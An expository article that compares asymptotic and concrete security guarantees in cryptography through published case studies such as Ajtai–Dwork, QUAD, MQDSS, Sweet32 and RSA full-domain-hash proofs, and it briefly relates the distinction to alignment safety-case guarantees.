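# Asymptotic and concrete bounds in formal guarantees of AI safety

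## What is the difference between an asymptotic and a concrete guarantee?

A mathematical guarantee of safety is a theorem that limits how often a system can fail under stated conditions. An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as some quantity grows without limit, such as the length of a secret key or the amount of data behind an AI system. A concrete guarantee gives numbers, or a formula that takes numbers, for a system of one particular size. Cryptographers have worked with both for decades, and several research programmes in AI safety now offer one or the other for AI systems. The same proof often yields both, but they can still lead to opposite decisions about whether a system is fit for use, as a small example from cryptography shows.

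### One bound at two sizes

A block cipher is an algorithm that takes a secret key and a block of n bits and returns another block of n bits. Under any one key, different inputs always give different outputs, since otherwise the recipient could not decrypt. The old American standard, DES, uses 64-bit blocks, and its successor, AES, uses 128-bit blocks.

Proofs about encryption are much easier if we treat the cipher as a random function, with each output drawn independently from 2^n equally likely values. This is slightly wrong because a random function sometimes repeats an output and a cipher never does. An attacker who sees q outputs can look for a repeat among about q²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/2^n, so the chance of finding one is about q²/2^(n+1). Rogaway (2011), in *Evaluation of Some Blockcipher Modes of Operation*, gives this as a standard limit on how well anyone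 who asks for at most q outputs can tell a random function from a random repeat-free one, whatever their computing power. Cryptographers call it the birthday bound, after the puzzle in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely.

For any q that grows only as a power of n, the bound falls towards zero extremely fast as n grows. By the asymptotic standard the matter ends there. With actual numbers in the formula, it looks like this:

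| Blocks encrypted (q) | Bound for 64-bit blocks | Bound for 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 2^-25 | 2^-89 |
| 2^32 | 1/2 | 2^-65 |
| 2^40 | above 1 | 2^-49 |
| 2^64 | above 1 | 1/2 |

Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) point out in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* that with 64-bit blocks the protection is gone after around 2^32 blocks, which is only 32 GB of data. They also used this weakness to build attacks on real internet traffic. With 128-bit blocks, the same number of blocks leaves a risk of 2^-65.

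A probability bound above 1 is vacuous, meaning that it is true but useless. It doesn't show that an attack exists, because the real risk could be far below the bound. In this case, the risk is close to the bound. Lecture slides by Heninger, a cryptographer at UC San Diego, give an attack whose success probability is at least 0.3·q(q−1)/2^n, which is within a factor of two of the upper bound for large q. The attack depends on the block length, so a longer key doesn't help.

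Standards bodies now do this kind of calculation. NIST, the US standards agency, proposes an encryption method for 256-bit blocks in its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). Each message would start from a random 192-bit number that should never repeat, and NIST calculates that limiting each key to 2^64 uses would hold the chance of a repeat to 2^-64.

### The vocabulary

In the example, "success" means the attacker's *advantage* in the following test. The attacker receives a sealed box that holds either the real cipher, under a random key, or a random function that never repeats an output, and must say which it is. The advantage is the probability of answering "cipher" when the box holds the cipher, minus the probability of answering "cipher" when it doesn't. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Boneh and Shoup (2017) show in *A Graduate Course in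 Applied Cryptography* that the advantage is twice the amount by which the attacker's probability of answering correctly exceeds 1/2, so an advantage of 1/2 means a correct answer three times out of four.

The *security parameter* is the number a designer raises to make a scheme harder to break, often the length of a key. Boneh and Shoup compare it to a dial that trades speed for security. *Bits of security* are the base-2 logarithm of the work that a successful attack needs. According to Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, trying every 60-bit key would take a 4 GHz desktop about nine years and a supercomputer of the book's time about a minute. For 80-bit keys, the same supercomputer would need two years. The number of bits always depends on the attack. For example, AES can use a 256-bit key, but a contributor to the forum thread *NIST requests public comments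 on Rijndael-256* objects that NIST's current rules for one popular mode allow only 64 bits of security against attackers who just want to tell ciphertext from noise.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time is at most some fixed polynomial in n. A function of n is *negligible* if, for every positive constant c, it eventually stays below 1/n^c. For example, 2^-n is negligible, but 1/n^100 is not.

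The last term, *reduction*, names the kind of proof cryptographers use. Nobody knows how to prove outright that a practical cipher is hard to break, so cryptographers prove that anyone who could break the larger scheme could also break the cipher inside it. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) describes the proof as simple code wrapped around a program that breaks the scheme, which produces a program that breaks the component.

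Counter mode, a common way of encrypting long messages, makes a good specimen. The sender runs the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on through the cipher and adds the outputs to the message, block by block. Suppose an attacker, Alice, can tell which of two messages of her choosing the sender encrypted. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, turn her into a test of the cipher in this way:

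1. The tester, Bob, holds a box with either the cipher or a random function inside.
2. Alice submits her two messages. Bob tosses a coin, encrypts one of them using the box, and gives her the result.
3. If Alice names the right message, Bob bets on the cipher. If she names the wrong one, he bets on the random function.

If the box contains a random function, every block of the message gets fresh random bits added to it, and Alice can do no better than chance. If it contains the cipher, she beats chance by half her advantage. So Bob's advantage is half of Alice's, and if nobody can have a large advantage against the cipher, Alice can't have one against counter mode.

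### The two forms of the theorem

The concrete result for counter mode bounds the advantage of an attacker who runs for time t and sees q encrypted blocks. That advantage is at most twice the best advantage anyone can get, in time t and with q queries, at telling the cipher from a random function. Unlike a random function, the cipher never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the birthday bound applies here too. The attacker's advantage is therefore at most twice the sum of q²/2^(n+1) and the best advantage at telling the cipher from a random permutation.

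Although the birthday term can be calculated, any figure for the cipher's own weakness is a conjecture. Rogaway remarks that one could conjecture, for example, that an attacker's advantage against AES is below 2^-10 with 2^50 queries and 2^90 units of time, but that nobody can prove such a statement and that making it has little value. A concrete guarantee has the general form "any attacker who runs for time at most t succeeds with probability at most ε", and it usually depends on an unproven assumption of the same form about something simpler.

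Under an asymptotic guarantee, every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible probability of success. Katz and Lindell explain that "negligible" here means that for every such attacker and every polynomial p, there is some size N such that the attacker succeeds with probability below 1/p(n) at every size n above N. The guarantee does not cover sizes up to N, and N may be different for each attacker and each polynomial.

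Asymptotic guarantees do not apply to DES or AES, because these ciphers come in one or a few fixed sizes and have no size n that can grow to infinity. Bellare and colleagues therefore do not formally define a "secure" cipher. Every cipher is insecure to some degree, and they prove theorems about how much of that insecurity reaches the user.

### Why theorists use asymptotic statements

Katz and Lindell use the asymptotic form throughout their book, though they concede that users ultimately want concrete guarantees. Their first argument for the asymptotic form is that concrete guarantees are awkward to state. For example, the claim that no attacker can break a scheme in five years with probability above ε doesn't specify whether the attacker uses a desktop or a network of hundreds of machines, today's processors or the next generation's, or off-the-shelf code or code built for the job. It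 also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps going for ten years.

Working with polynomial time avoids most of these questions. Reasonable models of computation can simulate one another with polynomial slowdown, so an attack that runs in polynomial time on one runs in polynomial time on all of them, and the theorist doesn't have to choose a machine.

The asymptotic definitions also compose. The sum of two negligible probabilities is negligible, and so is a negligible probability times any polynomial. A protocol can therefore call a component thousands of times, and a second protocol can call the first, without anyone tracking how the failure probabilities add up. A concrete guarantee requires that tracking, because a component that fails with probability 2^-40 per call may fail with probability up to 2^-10 over 2^30 calls.

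Bellare, who did as much as anyone to move the field towards concrete statements, grants that the asymptotic framework suited a discipline still working out deep ideas, and credits it with definitions for many of the central tools of cryptography. The idea behind the framework is older than the discipline, and the textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* (2021) credits the mathematician John Nash with suggesting that one ask how the effort an attack requires scales as the parameter grows.

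Another defence of asymptotic guarantees is that they lose no information. Katz and Lindell hold that an asymptotic claim can generally be turned into a concrete bound for any n. Bellare agrees that readers can find the numbers in the proof, but he objects that if all that counts is whether a reduction is polynomial, nobody has an incentive to improve it. Bellare and colleagues compare this to asking only whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, when most of the study of algorithms consists of finding faster algorithms for problems that already have one.

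### Where an asymptotic statement can hide weakness

Constants and exponents are one place where asymptotic and concrete guarantees can differ. Katz and Lindell imagine a scheme that an attacker can break in n³ minutes with probability 2^40/2^n. That probability is negligible, so the scheme counts as asymptotically secure. At n = 40, though, the attack takes about six weeks and always works. At n = 50 it takes three months and works about one time in a thousand, and the danger disappears only at much larger values of n. Exponents can matter as much as constants. In the birthday bound, the asymptotic theorem covers both an attacker who collects n^5 blocks and one who collects n^6, because both numbers are polynomial in n. For n = 64, the bound is 1/32 against the first attacker and vacuous against the second.

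The classification can also overstate a risk. A success probability of 1/n^100 does not count as negligible, but at n = 128 it is 2^-700, which is too small to matter in practice.

An asymptotic guarantee also leaves open the size at which the trend begins. Katz and Lindell compare three negligible functions, 2^-n, 2^-√n and n^(-log n), with logarithms to base 2. These drop below 1/n^5 at n = 23, about n = 3,500 and n = 33, respectively. At n = 128, their values are 2^-128, roughly 1 in 2,500, and 2^-49. In the long run 2^-√n does become smaller than n^(-log n), but only for n above 65,536. Someone who knew only that a scheme's failure probability was negligible could not tell which of these functions described it.

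The reduction can also weaken a guarantee. In the counter-mode proof Bob lost a factor of two, which hardly matters, but other proofs lose far more. Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, measures the loss as a *tightness gap*. If an attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the solver built from it takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, the gap is T′ε/(Tε′). An asymptotic theorem allows any polynomial gap. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, considers a reduction that turns an attack of time T into a solution of time T². If the underlying problem takes 2^80 steps, such a proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^40 steps. This doesn't show that the scheme is weak, he notes, since a tighter proof may exist that nobody has found. Even a loose reduction rules out attacks that bypass the hard problem altogether, and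 in his experience design errors usually show up as attacks of that kind.

### The phrase in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have adopted the term with a somewhat different meaning. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "asymptotic guarantees" in its 2025 research agenda for proofs that a process with "enough resources" will produce a system that meets some specification. These resources include the quality of human data, training time and the capacity of the neural network. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses a related definition, an argument that high performance during training implies approximate alignment. This definition starts from high performance rather than ample resources. Connecting the two requires evidence that training with ample resources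 leads to high performance, which UK AISI treats as something to show separately.

Such a guarantee is attractive as a middle ground between testing current models and full formal verification. UK AISI worries that the tests may be too weak as evidence about later models, and that full verification may be too hard to achieve.

The cryptographic definition requires the probability of failure to shrink faster than one over any polynomial, whereas "enough resources" doesn't specify a rate. A particular theorem may supply one, and UK AISI expects results from learning theory to guarantee success in a fraction 1−ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. But the phrase alone could mean more resources than anyone could provide.

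It also matters who is burdened by a larger n. In cryptography the designer raises n, which gives honest users longer keys and slower programs but increases the attacker's work much faster. Faster hardware therefore favours the defence, as an invented scheme from Katz and Lindell shows. Honest users need 10^6·n² processor cycles, and an attacker who spends 10^8·n^4 cycles succeeds with probability at most 2^(-n/2). On 2 GHz machines with n = 80, the users wait 3.2 seconds, and the attacker works for three weeks for a chance of at most 2^-40. If everyone's machines become four times as fast, the users can double n and still wait 3.2 seconds, but the attacker needs more than 13 weeks for a chance of at most 2^-80.

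The alignment definition gives the developer no similar advantage. The developer has to supply human judgments, computing time and a large enough network, and there is no separate attacker whose work grows faster. Increasing the network's size also raises a problem, because a network with more capacity is typically a more capable system, so the developer gets part of the guarantee by enlarging the system that needs guaranteeing. A concrete version would have to specify the number and accuracy of the human judgments, the amount of training, the size of the network, and a maximum error rate ε.

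## Which schemes with security proofs failed at the sizes people used?

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists several ways a scheme with a security proof can fail. Its designers may have described it carelessly, assumed too weak an attacker, relied on a bad assumption or made a mistake in the proof. The paper also lists a subtler failure, in which the proof is correct but the guarantee is "meaningless for practical parameter sizes". Four schemes come close to that description: a lattice-based cryptosystem, a stream cipher, a signature scheme and an old cipher for web traffic. The theorem was still true after the attack in all four cases, but only the signature scheme is a clean example of a true theorem applied at the wrong size.

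### The Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem

A lattice is a regular grid of points in n-dimensional space. Finding the shortest vector between two of its points is easy in two dimensions, but the known methods slow down sharply as n grows. In 1997 Ajtai and Dwork built a public-key cryptosystem on this problem. Its private key describes a set of parallel, evenly spaced planes, and its public key is a long list of random points very close to those planes. The sender encrypts one bit at a time. To send a 0, she adds up a random selection of the points, which gives another point near a plane. To send a 1, she picks a point completely at random. Someone who knows where the planes are can easily tell the two apart by checking whether the point is near one.

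Ajtai and Dwork proved that anyone who can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without the private key, with an advantage of at least one over some polynomial in n, can also find the shortest vector in every n-dimensional lattice where that vector is unique. Unique here means that any lattice vector up to n^8 times as long points along the same line. The result became famous because it covers every such lattice. Cryptographers usually have to assume that a problem is hard for randomly chosen instances, but here it was enough to assume that the worst instances are hard.

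In *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem* (1998), Nguyen and Stern called the scheme a masterpiece from a theoretical point of view and then tried to recover its private keys. The security theorem doesn't specify a value of n, so they chose their own. At n = 8, they recovered the key exactly in about three and a half hours on a 170 MHz workstation. At n = 32, they ran only part of the attack. Each run took less than four hours and produced 60 of the 32,767 vectors they needed. They estimated that one machine could collect enough vectors in under 100 days, and that the work could be split across many machines.

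The cryptosystem was already awkward to use at n = 32. The public key takes up 20 megabytes, and each bit of the message becomes 6,144 bits of ciphertext, so a one-kilobyte message grows to about 6 megabytes. Nguyen and Stern conclude that a secure version would need very large keys, but they don't name a safe value of n. Their formula for the minimum key size, n^5 log n bits, gives about 800 megabytes at n = 64 and 30 gigabytes at n = 128.

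None of this contradicts the theorem, because at n = 32 the supposedly hard problem is easy. The theorem is about lattices in which every vector up to 32^8, or 2^40, times as long as the shortest one is parallel to it. LLL, a standard polynomial-time algorithm, always finds a vector at most 2^(n/2) times as long as the shortest, which is 2^16 times here. In these lattices, that vector must be parallel to the shortest one, so LLL has found it. The same argument holds at n = 100, where the public key would already take up about 8 gigabytes.

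Nguyen and Stern also proved a converse, that a good enough method for approximating lattice problems would break the cryptosystem, so its security depends on how hard those problems are. In practice, lattice algorithms had repeatedly done better than their guarantees, so small dimensions offered little security.

In this case, a true theorem was applied at the wrong size, but no user had chosen that size. Nguyen and Stern picked n = 8 and n = 32 themselves, and they found that no size looked both safe and practical. They judged the cryptosystem to be "only of theoretical importance" unless someone found major improvements.

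### The QUAD stream cipher

A stream cipher stretches a short secret into a long run of bits, the keystream, which the sender adds to the message. In the cipher QUAD, the secret is a list of n numbers from a finite field, a number system with q elements. When q = 2, the numbers are bits. At each step, the cipher evaluates a public set of quadratic polynomials at these numbers, releases some of the results as keystream and keeps the rest as the next secret list.

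Berbain, Gilbert and Patarin presented QUAD in 2006 as a practical cipher with provable security. They proved that, over the field with q = 2 elements, anyone who can tell the keystream from random bits can solve random systems of quadratic equations. This problem, known as MQ, is NP-hard in general, and nobody had an efficient method for random systems with more than about 100 unknowns.

Unlike Ajtai and Dwork, the cipher's designers gave an explicit formula. If an attack takes time T and has advantage ε after λ steps of the cipher, the equation solver built from it succeeds with probability ε/(8λ) and takes time roughly T · 2^7·n²λ²/ε². The designers wanted 80 bits of security for up to 2^40 bits of keystream, against attackers with an advantage of 1/100. For those targets, the formula requires n to be greater than 350. At n = 256, the proof covers only 2^22 bits of keystream (half a megabyte)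 per key and starting value.

They then recommended n = 160 with 2^40 bits of keystream. They acknowledged that the proof doesn't cover these parameters, but expected the cipher to provide about 80 bits of security because the reduction was probably not the best possible.

Speed was a reason to keep n small. Even at n = 160, QUAD needed 2,915 processor cycles per byte, compared with 25 for AES. Larger fields made it faster. In their conference talk, the designers gave speeds for three versions, which represented a 160-bit secret as 160 bits, as 40 numbers from a field of 16 elements, or as 20 numbers from a field of 256 elements. On a 64-bit machine, the last was five times as fast as the first. The designers reported no speeds for n = 256 or n = 350.

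A year later, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of QUAD*, worked out what the proof meant for each version:

| Field size (q) and secret length (n) | Cost of solving the equations | Cost of breaking the cipher | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 256, n = 20 | 2^45 cycles | 2^66 cycles | No |
| q = 16, n = 40 | 2^71 cycles | about 2^100 cycles | No |
| q = 2, n = 160 | about 2^140 cycles | no feasible attack known | No |
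| q = 2, n = 256 | about 2^205 multiplications | no feasible attack known | Up to 2^22 bits of keystream |
| q = 2, n = 350 | about 2^263 multiplications | no feasible attack known | Yes, unless someone finds a faster way to solve the equations |

Yang and colleagues solved the equations behind the q = 256 version the evening they began studying the cipher. The attack on the cipher itself recovers the whole secret from the first 40 bytes of keystream. It would take an estimated 2^66 cycles, or about 780 years on one 3 GHz processor core. They tested the attack on secrets of 6 to 15 numbers instead of 20, and the running times matched their predictions.

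The other two versions from the talk had different problems. For q = 16, solving the equations takes fewer than the 2^80 steps that the designers were aiming for. A tighter proof couldn't help, because it would still rely on the false assumption that the equations are hard to solve. Yang and colleagues call such a version "unprovable", though they knew of no attack on the cipher that took fewer than 2^80 steps. For the recommended version, with q = 2 and n = 160, the equations look hard, but not hard enough to make up for the loss in the proof. For the proof to guarantee security at the target level, solving them would have to take about 2^223 steps, but the estimate was 2^140, a gap that a tighter proof might close.

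Every attack in the paper takes time exponential in n for a fixed field, so none of them breaks QUAD asymptotically. But Yang and colleagues note that the base of the exponential is surprisingly small, so n has to be surprisingly large to resist them.

The attack doesn't contradict the theorem either, but QUAD fits the pattern only partly. The designers proved their theorem for q = 2, and the broken version has q = 256, so it had no proof of its own. Arditti, Berbain and colleagues, in a later overview of the cipher, also tie the proof to the binary case. The version that the designers recommended was also outside the proof, but it survived. Yang and colleagues concluded that people should stop describing QUAD as one cipher, because no single version had both the advertised speed and the advertised proof.

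### The MQDSS signature scheme

MQDSS is a digital signature scheme that also relies on the difficulty of solving quadratic equations. Its designers entered it in NIST's competition for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, and by 2019 it had reached the second round.

The scheme is based on an exchange in which Alice convinces Bob that she knows the solution to a public set of equations, without revealing it. In each round, Alice commits to some values. Bob sends a random challenge with 31 possible values, and after she answers, he sends a second with two possible values, which she also answers. An impostor can pass a round by guessing either challenge in advance, and so passes with probability 1/2 + 1/62, or about 52%. The chance of passing all 135 rounds is below 2^-128.

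A signer has no verifier sending her challenges, so she computes them by applying a hash function to the message and her earlier values, which gives numbers that look random. The designers proved that these signatures are asymptotically secure. If the hash function behaves like a truly random one and an impostor has a negligible chance of surviving all the rounds, then a polynomial-time forger has a negligible chance of success.

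The team noted that the proof wasn't tight, but it chose the number of rounds based on an impostor's chance of success in the live conversation, without allowing for any loss in the proof. That gave 135 rounds for 128 bits of security. Being more cautious would have meant longer signatures, because every extra round adds length. The team had lowered its recommended parameters in 2018, after noticing that it had mistakenly picked the original ones for a higher security level.

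Kales and Zaverucha (2019), in *Forgery Attacks on MQDSSv2.0*, showed why the live conversation is a bad guide to how hard a signature is to forge. An impostor facing Bob has one attempt and has to be lucky in every round. A forger alone with a hash function can retry as often as she likes and work on the two sets of challenges separately. At the 128-bit level, she retries until at least 41 of the 31-valued challenges match her guesses. She then has to guess the two-valued challenges correctly only in the remaining rounds, of which there are at most 94. The work for the two stages adds instead of multiplying, for a total of about 2^95 hash computations.

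| Claimed security | Rounds | Cost of a forgery | Rounds needed to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 135 | 2^95 | 184 |
| 192 bits | 202 | 2^141 | 277 |
| 256 bits (not submitted to NIST) | 268 | 2^180 | 370 |

At each level, the scheme has between a quarter and a third fewer bits of security than claimed. Moving up a level makes forgery harder but also increases the shortfall.

Kales and Zaverucha ran the attack only on a reduced version with 40 rounds and full-size equations, which should have had about 38 bits of security by the designers' formula. Their program forged signatures in 1 to 12 minutes on a desktop PC. It used about 2^28 hash computations on average, about half the 2^29 they had predicted.

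The MQDSS team publicly confirmed the attack the next day. They pointed out that it still takes exponential time, so roughly 1.5 times as many rounds would stop it, and that it "does not invalidate our security proof". Kales and Zaverucha had also found no flaw in the proof. But the team conceded that they had assumed part of the proof's looseness was a "proof-artifact", and that this part now corresponded to a real attack. *An Attack on Some Signature Schemes Constructed from Five-Pass Identification Schemes* (Kales and Zaverucha, 2020) reports that the team later revised their parameters.

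This case fits the pattern exactly because the theorem was correct and applied to the scheme as submitted, the designers had officially proposed the sizes, and the attack took far fewer steps than they had claimed it would. Increasing the number of rounds fixed the problem without changing the design. A forgery that takes 2^95 steps is a serious breach of a 128-bit claim, but an ordinary criminal could not carry it out.

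### Sweet32 and 64-bit blocks

Sweet32, Bhargavan and Leurent's set of attacks on 64-bit block ciphers, worked against software in everyday use. The relevant theorem was nearly twenty years old and came from the 1997 paper that proved counter mode secure. That paper also covers CBC, an older mode that mixes each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. The CBC guarantee also includes a birthday term, and with 64-bit blocks that term makes the guarantee useless at around 32 GB of data under one key.

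In 2016 nearly all secure web servers still supported Triple-DES, which strengthens DES by applying it three times but keeps its 64-bit blocks. Browsers used it for roughly 1–2% of their secure connections.

When two ciphertext blocks are equal in CBC mode, an eavesdropper learns the difference between the two corresponding message blocks, and if she already knows one, she can work out the other. In Bhargavan and Leurent's demonstration, a malicious script made a browser repeatedly send the same secret login cookie to a website through a single connection. They estimated that recovering the cookie takes around 785 GB of captured traffic and less than two days.

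That volume is more than 20 times the 32 GB at which the guarantee runs out. Repeats begin to appear at around 32 GB, but most of them pair two blocks that the eavesdropper already knows, so she has to wait for a useful one. At 785 GB, or about 2^36.5 blocks, the birthday formula gives an upper limit of 256 on a probability. Since no probability can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at that size, and the attack doesn't contradict it.

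Sweet32 is the only one of the four attacks that recovered a real secret from a widely deployed system at full size. It is only partly an example of a misleading theorem, because the birthday term gave the correct limit for 64-bit blocks. The attack worked because some web servers kept using the same key for a connection long after it had passed that limit.

### How rare the clean cases are

In each case, the weak size had a practical advantage. A small n kept the Ajtai–Dwork key down to megabytes, a large field and a short list made QUAD five times faster, and fewer rounds gave MQDSS shorter signatures. Triple-DES kept new software compatible with old. The theorems gave no reason to avoid these sizes unless someone worked out the concrete bounds. QUAD's designers did work them out, but recommended the smaller size anyway.

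After MQDSS, schemes with a similar design come closest to a clear case. Kales and Zaverucha found that their attack also works against PKP-DSS, a signature scheme with the same five-message structure but a different hard problem. The designers of CROSS, a candidate in a later NIST competition, used a version of the attack to set their parameters. Battagliola, Longo and colleagues then found a better attack, described in *A Revision of CROSS Security*. It reduced the security of the weakest first-round version from 128 bits to about 97. Another version designed for 128-bit security fell to about 120 bits, while the versions tuned for speed kept their full security.

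The same paper contains both the first explicit proof that CROSS is secure and an attack on the proposed sizes. Nobody had relied on that proof when choosing the parameters. All three breaks also use the same insight, that a forger can attack the two sets of challenges separately, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than three unrelated failures would be.

Other well-known failures of schemes with proofs have causes unrelated to size. Bluetooth's pairing protocol had a proof published in 2009, but an attack in 2018 worked on every implementation. Koblitz and Menezes attribute the failure to a difference between the protocol in the proof and the one in the devices.

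Many schemes have loose proofs and no known attack. A much-studied example is the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits. Its inventors proved that anyone who can break it can factor large numbers, with a polynomial loss of efficiency. Before the QUAD paper, Koblitz and Menezes had worked out that this loss leaves the generator's common sizes without a meaningful guarantee. Yet Yang and colleagues, who were looking for this kind of problem, knew of no feasible attack on any proposed size. They suggest treating such sizes as "unproven". The lack of a proof is a reason not to advertise them as provably secure, but it doesn't suggest that they are weak.

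A loose proof is therefore poor evidence that a scheme will be broken, and years without an attack are some evidence that it won't be. But the MQDSS designers had studied their proof closely and still misjudged which part of its looseness an attacker could use, and they learned of the mistake when someone sent them the attack.

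## How does a proof lose strength between the theorem and a real key size?

The kind of looseness that the MQDSS designers misjudged enters a proof at particular steps, usually where the reduction has to guess something in advance or repeat something many times. We can calculate how much each step weakens the bound. The best-studied example is a simple RSA signature scheme.

### Signing with RSA

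An RSA public key consists of a large number N, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can raise a number x to the power e and take the remainder after dividing by N. Recovering x from the remainder, which cryptographers call inverting RSA, seems infeasible without a secret exponent that the key's owner computes from the primes.

In the full-domain-hash (FDH) signature scheme, the signer uses a public hash function to map the message to a number below N, then inverts RSA on that number to get the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e modulo N and comparing the result with the hash of the message.

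Suppose that a forger, Alice, can request signatures on messages of her choice and wins if she produces a valid signature on any other message. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, worked out how well Bob, who has no secret exponent, could use her to invert RSA. Their proof treats the hash function as a random function whose values Alice can only learn by asking Bob. Bob can therefore make up the hash values as he goes along, as long as they look random. Someone gives him a random number y to invert, and he proceeds like this:

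1. Bob guesses a position j, betting that Alice will forge a signature on the j-th message she asks him to hash.
2. For every other message, he picks a random r and announces r^e as the hash value. It looks random, and he already knows that the matching signature is r.
3. For the j-th message, he announces y.
4. When Alice requests a signature, he gives her the r for that message. If she requests one on the j-th message, he has to give up.
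5. If Alice forges a signature on the j-th message, that signature is the number he was looking for.

Bob has to guess because a forgery helps him only if it is on the one message he can't sign. He learns nothing new from a forgery on a message he could have signed himself.

If Alice asks for q_hash hash values and q_sig signatures, Bob's guess is right about once in q_hash + q_sig tries. So if nobody can invert RSA with probability above ε′, Alice's chance of forging is at most about (q_hash + q_sig)·ε′. Bob also does one RSA computation for each hash value, which adds to his running time.

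By the asymptotic standard this loss is harmless, since both numbers are polynomial. Bellare and Rogaway instead allowed Alice 2^60 hash values, which she can compute on her own machines, and 2^30 signatures, which the signer has to make for her. If the chance of inverting RSA is 2^-61, the theorem then limits her chance of forging only to 1/2, a loss of 60 bits. A useful limit requires a much smaller ε′, such as 2^-100, and assuming that requires a larger N, which makes signing slower.

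### Better guesses, and none at all

Bob wastes most of his opportunities by hiding y in a single hash value. Coron's *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (2000) has him hide it in many. For most messages, Bob still announces r^e, but for a small random share he announces y·r^e, with a fresh r each time. These values also look random, and if Alice forges a signature on one of these messages, Bob divides it by r to get his answer. He still can't sign these messages, so he fails if she requests a signature on any of them.

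The best share of unsignable messages is one in q_sig + 1, or about one in a billion with 2^30 signatures. Bob then has about a 37% chance of answering all billion signature requests, and Alice's forgery has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being on a message he can use. The proof therefore loses a factor of about 2.7·q_sig, or 2^31.4, and this loss no longer depends on the number of hash values. As Coron points out, Alice can compute as many hashes as her hardware allows, but a signer can refuse to sign more than 2^20 or 2^30 messages.

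Bellare and Rogaway had already avoided the guess by changing the scheme. In their probabilistic signature scheme (PSS), the signer adds a fresh random string, the *salt*, to the message before hashing it, so every message has many valid signatures. When Alice requests a signature, Bob picks the salt and makes sure he can sign that combination of message and salt. When she asks for a hash value directly, he builds y into the answer. Unless she is extremely lucky, her forgery has to use a combination she asked about directly, so it always helps him.

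Bob now fails only if certain random strings coincide. The theorem adds 3(q_sig + q_hash)²·(2^-k0 + 2^-k1) to ε′, whereas the FDH theorem multiplied ε′ by a large factor. Here k0 is the length of the salt and k1 is the length of a hash value inside the scheme. Bellare and Rogaway suggested that readers imagine 128 bits for each. But with the 2^60 hash values from their own example, the added term is about 2%, which is far larger than an ε′ of 2^-61. In *Optimal Security Proofs for PSS and other Signature Schemes* (2002), Coron calculated that under this theorem both lengths would have to be at least 180 bits. He then gave a new proof in which 30 bits of salt are enough for 2^30 signatures, although the hash value still needs its full length. With no salt, the proof loses about 30 bits of security, as it does for FDH, and each added bit of salt recovers about one of them.

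Here are the three proofs side by side, for 2^60 hash values and 2^30 signatures:

| Scheme and proof | Factor lost | Bits lost | Limit on forgery if ε′ = 2^-61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDH, Bellare and Rogaway | 2^60 | 60 | 1/2 |
| FDH, Coron | 2^31.4 | 31 | about 2^-30 |
| PSS with a 30-bit salt and a long hash value, Coron | 7 | 3 | about 2^-58 |

Longer keys have to make up for the bits of security lost in a proof. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that under their proof, FDH needs a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee of PSS with 1,024 bits. Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the length, so signing would take about 38 times as long. Coron's proof allows a shorter modulus. For 80 bits of security and 2^30 signatures, Kakvi and Kiltz's *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited* puts the length at 2,432 bits, compared with 1,248 bits if the proof were tight.

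Some guesses weaken a proof far more. A signature scheme is often easiest to prove secure against a forger who has to name her target message before she sees the public key. A standard trick extends such a proof to ordinary forgers by having Bob guess the target's hash value, which is usually 256 bits long. *Another Look at Tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2016) calculates the loss for a scheme based on factoring. The guess is right once in 2^256 tries, so a guarantee of 128 bits requires a factoring problem with 384 bits of security. N must then be about 40,000 bits long, compared with 3,072 without the guess. Nobody would deploy keys that long, so the extended theorem gives no guarantee in practice.

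### Can FDH have a tight proof?

Coron's 2002 paper also argues that his earlier proof for FDH was the best possible. Suppose there were a much better reduction, an algorithm that uses a forger to invert RSA and succeeds nearly every time the forger does. We could ask it for a signature on some message, then reset it to the moment before the request and submit the same signature as a forgery. After the reset, the reduction has not been asked to sign that message, so the forgery counts and it inverts RSA. The reduction can therefore invert RSA without a forger, so it can't exist if RSA is hard to invert.

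The argument allows a Bob who succeeds about once in q_sig attempts but rules out one who succeeds substantially more often. It applies to every hash-and-sign scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature. It does not apply to PSS, because a forger can return a different signature from the one Bob would have made.

In 2012 Kakvi and Kiltz found a gap in this argument, which relies on Bob giving the forger a genuine RSA key. If he hands out a fake key instead, each message has many valid signatures, and the one recovered by the reset might differ from the one a real forger would produce. Coron's result therefore holds only if anyone can check that a key is genuine, and nobody knows how to do that for RSA with the usual exponents.

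Kakvi and Kiltz then used fake keys to build a tight proof for FDH without changing the scheme. Their proof relies on the *phi-hiding assumption*, which roughly means that nobody can efficiently tell genuine keys from fake ones in which e divides (p−1)(q−1), where p and q are the secret primes. This is stronger than assuming that RSA is hard to invert, but for the sizes that matter, they knew of no way to break it except by factoring N.

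The size of the loss thus depends on which assumption the proof starts from, and a small change to the scheme can also have a large effect on it. Kakvi and Kiltz cite a result by Goh and colleagues that a single bit of salt gives FDH a tight proof from the ordinary RSA assumption. Each message then has two possible hash values. Bob sets them up so that he can sign one and use a forgery on the other to solve his RSA problem, and Alice picks the one he needs about half the time. It is hard to believe that one extra bit makes forgery a billion times harder.

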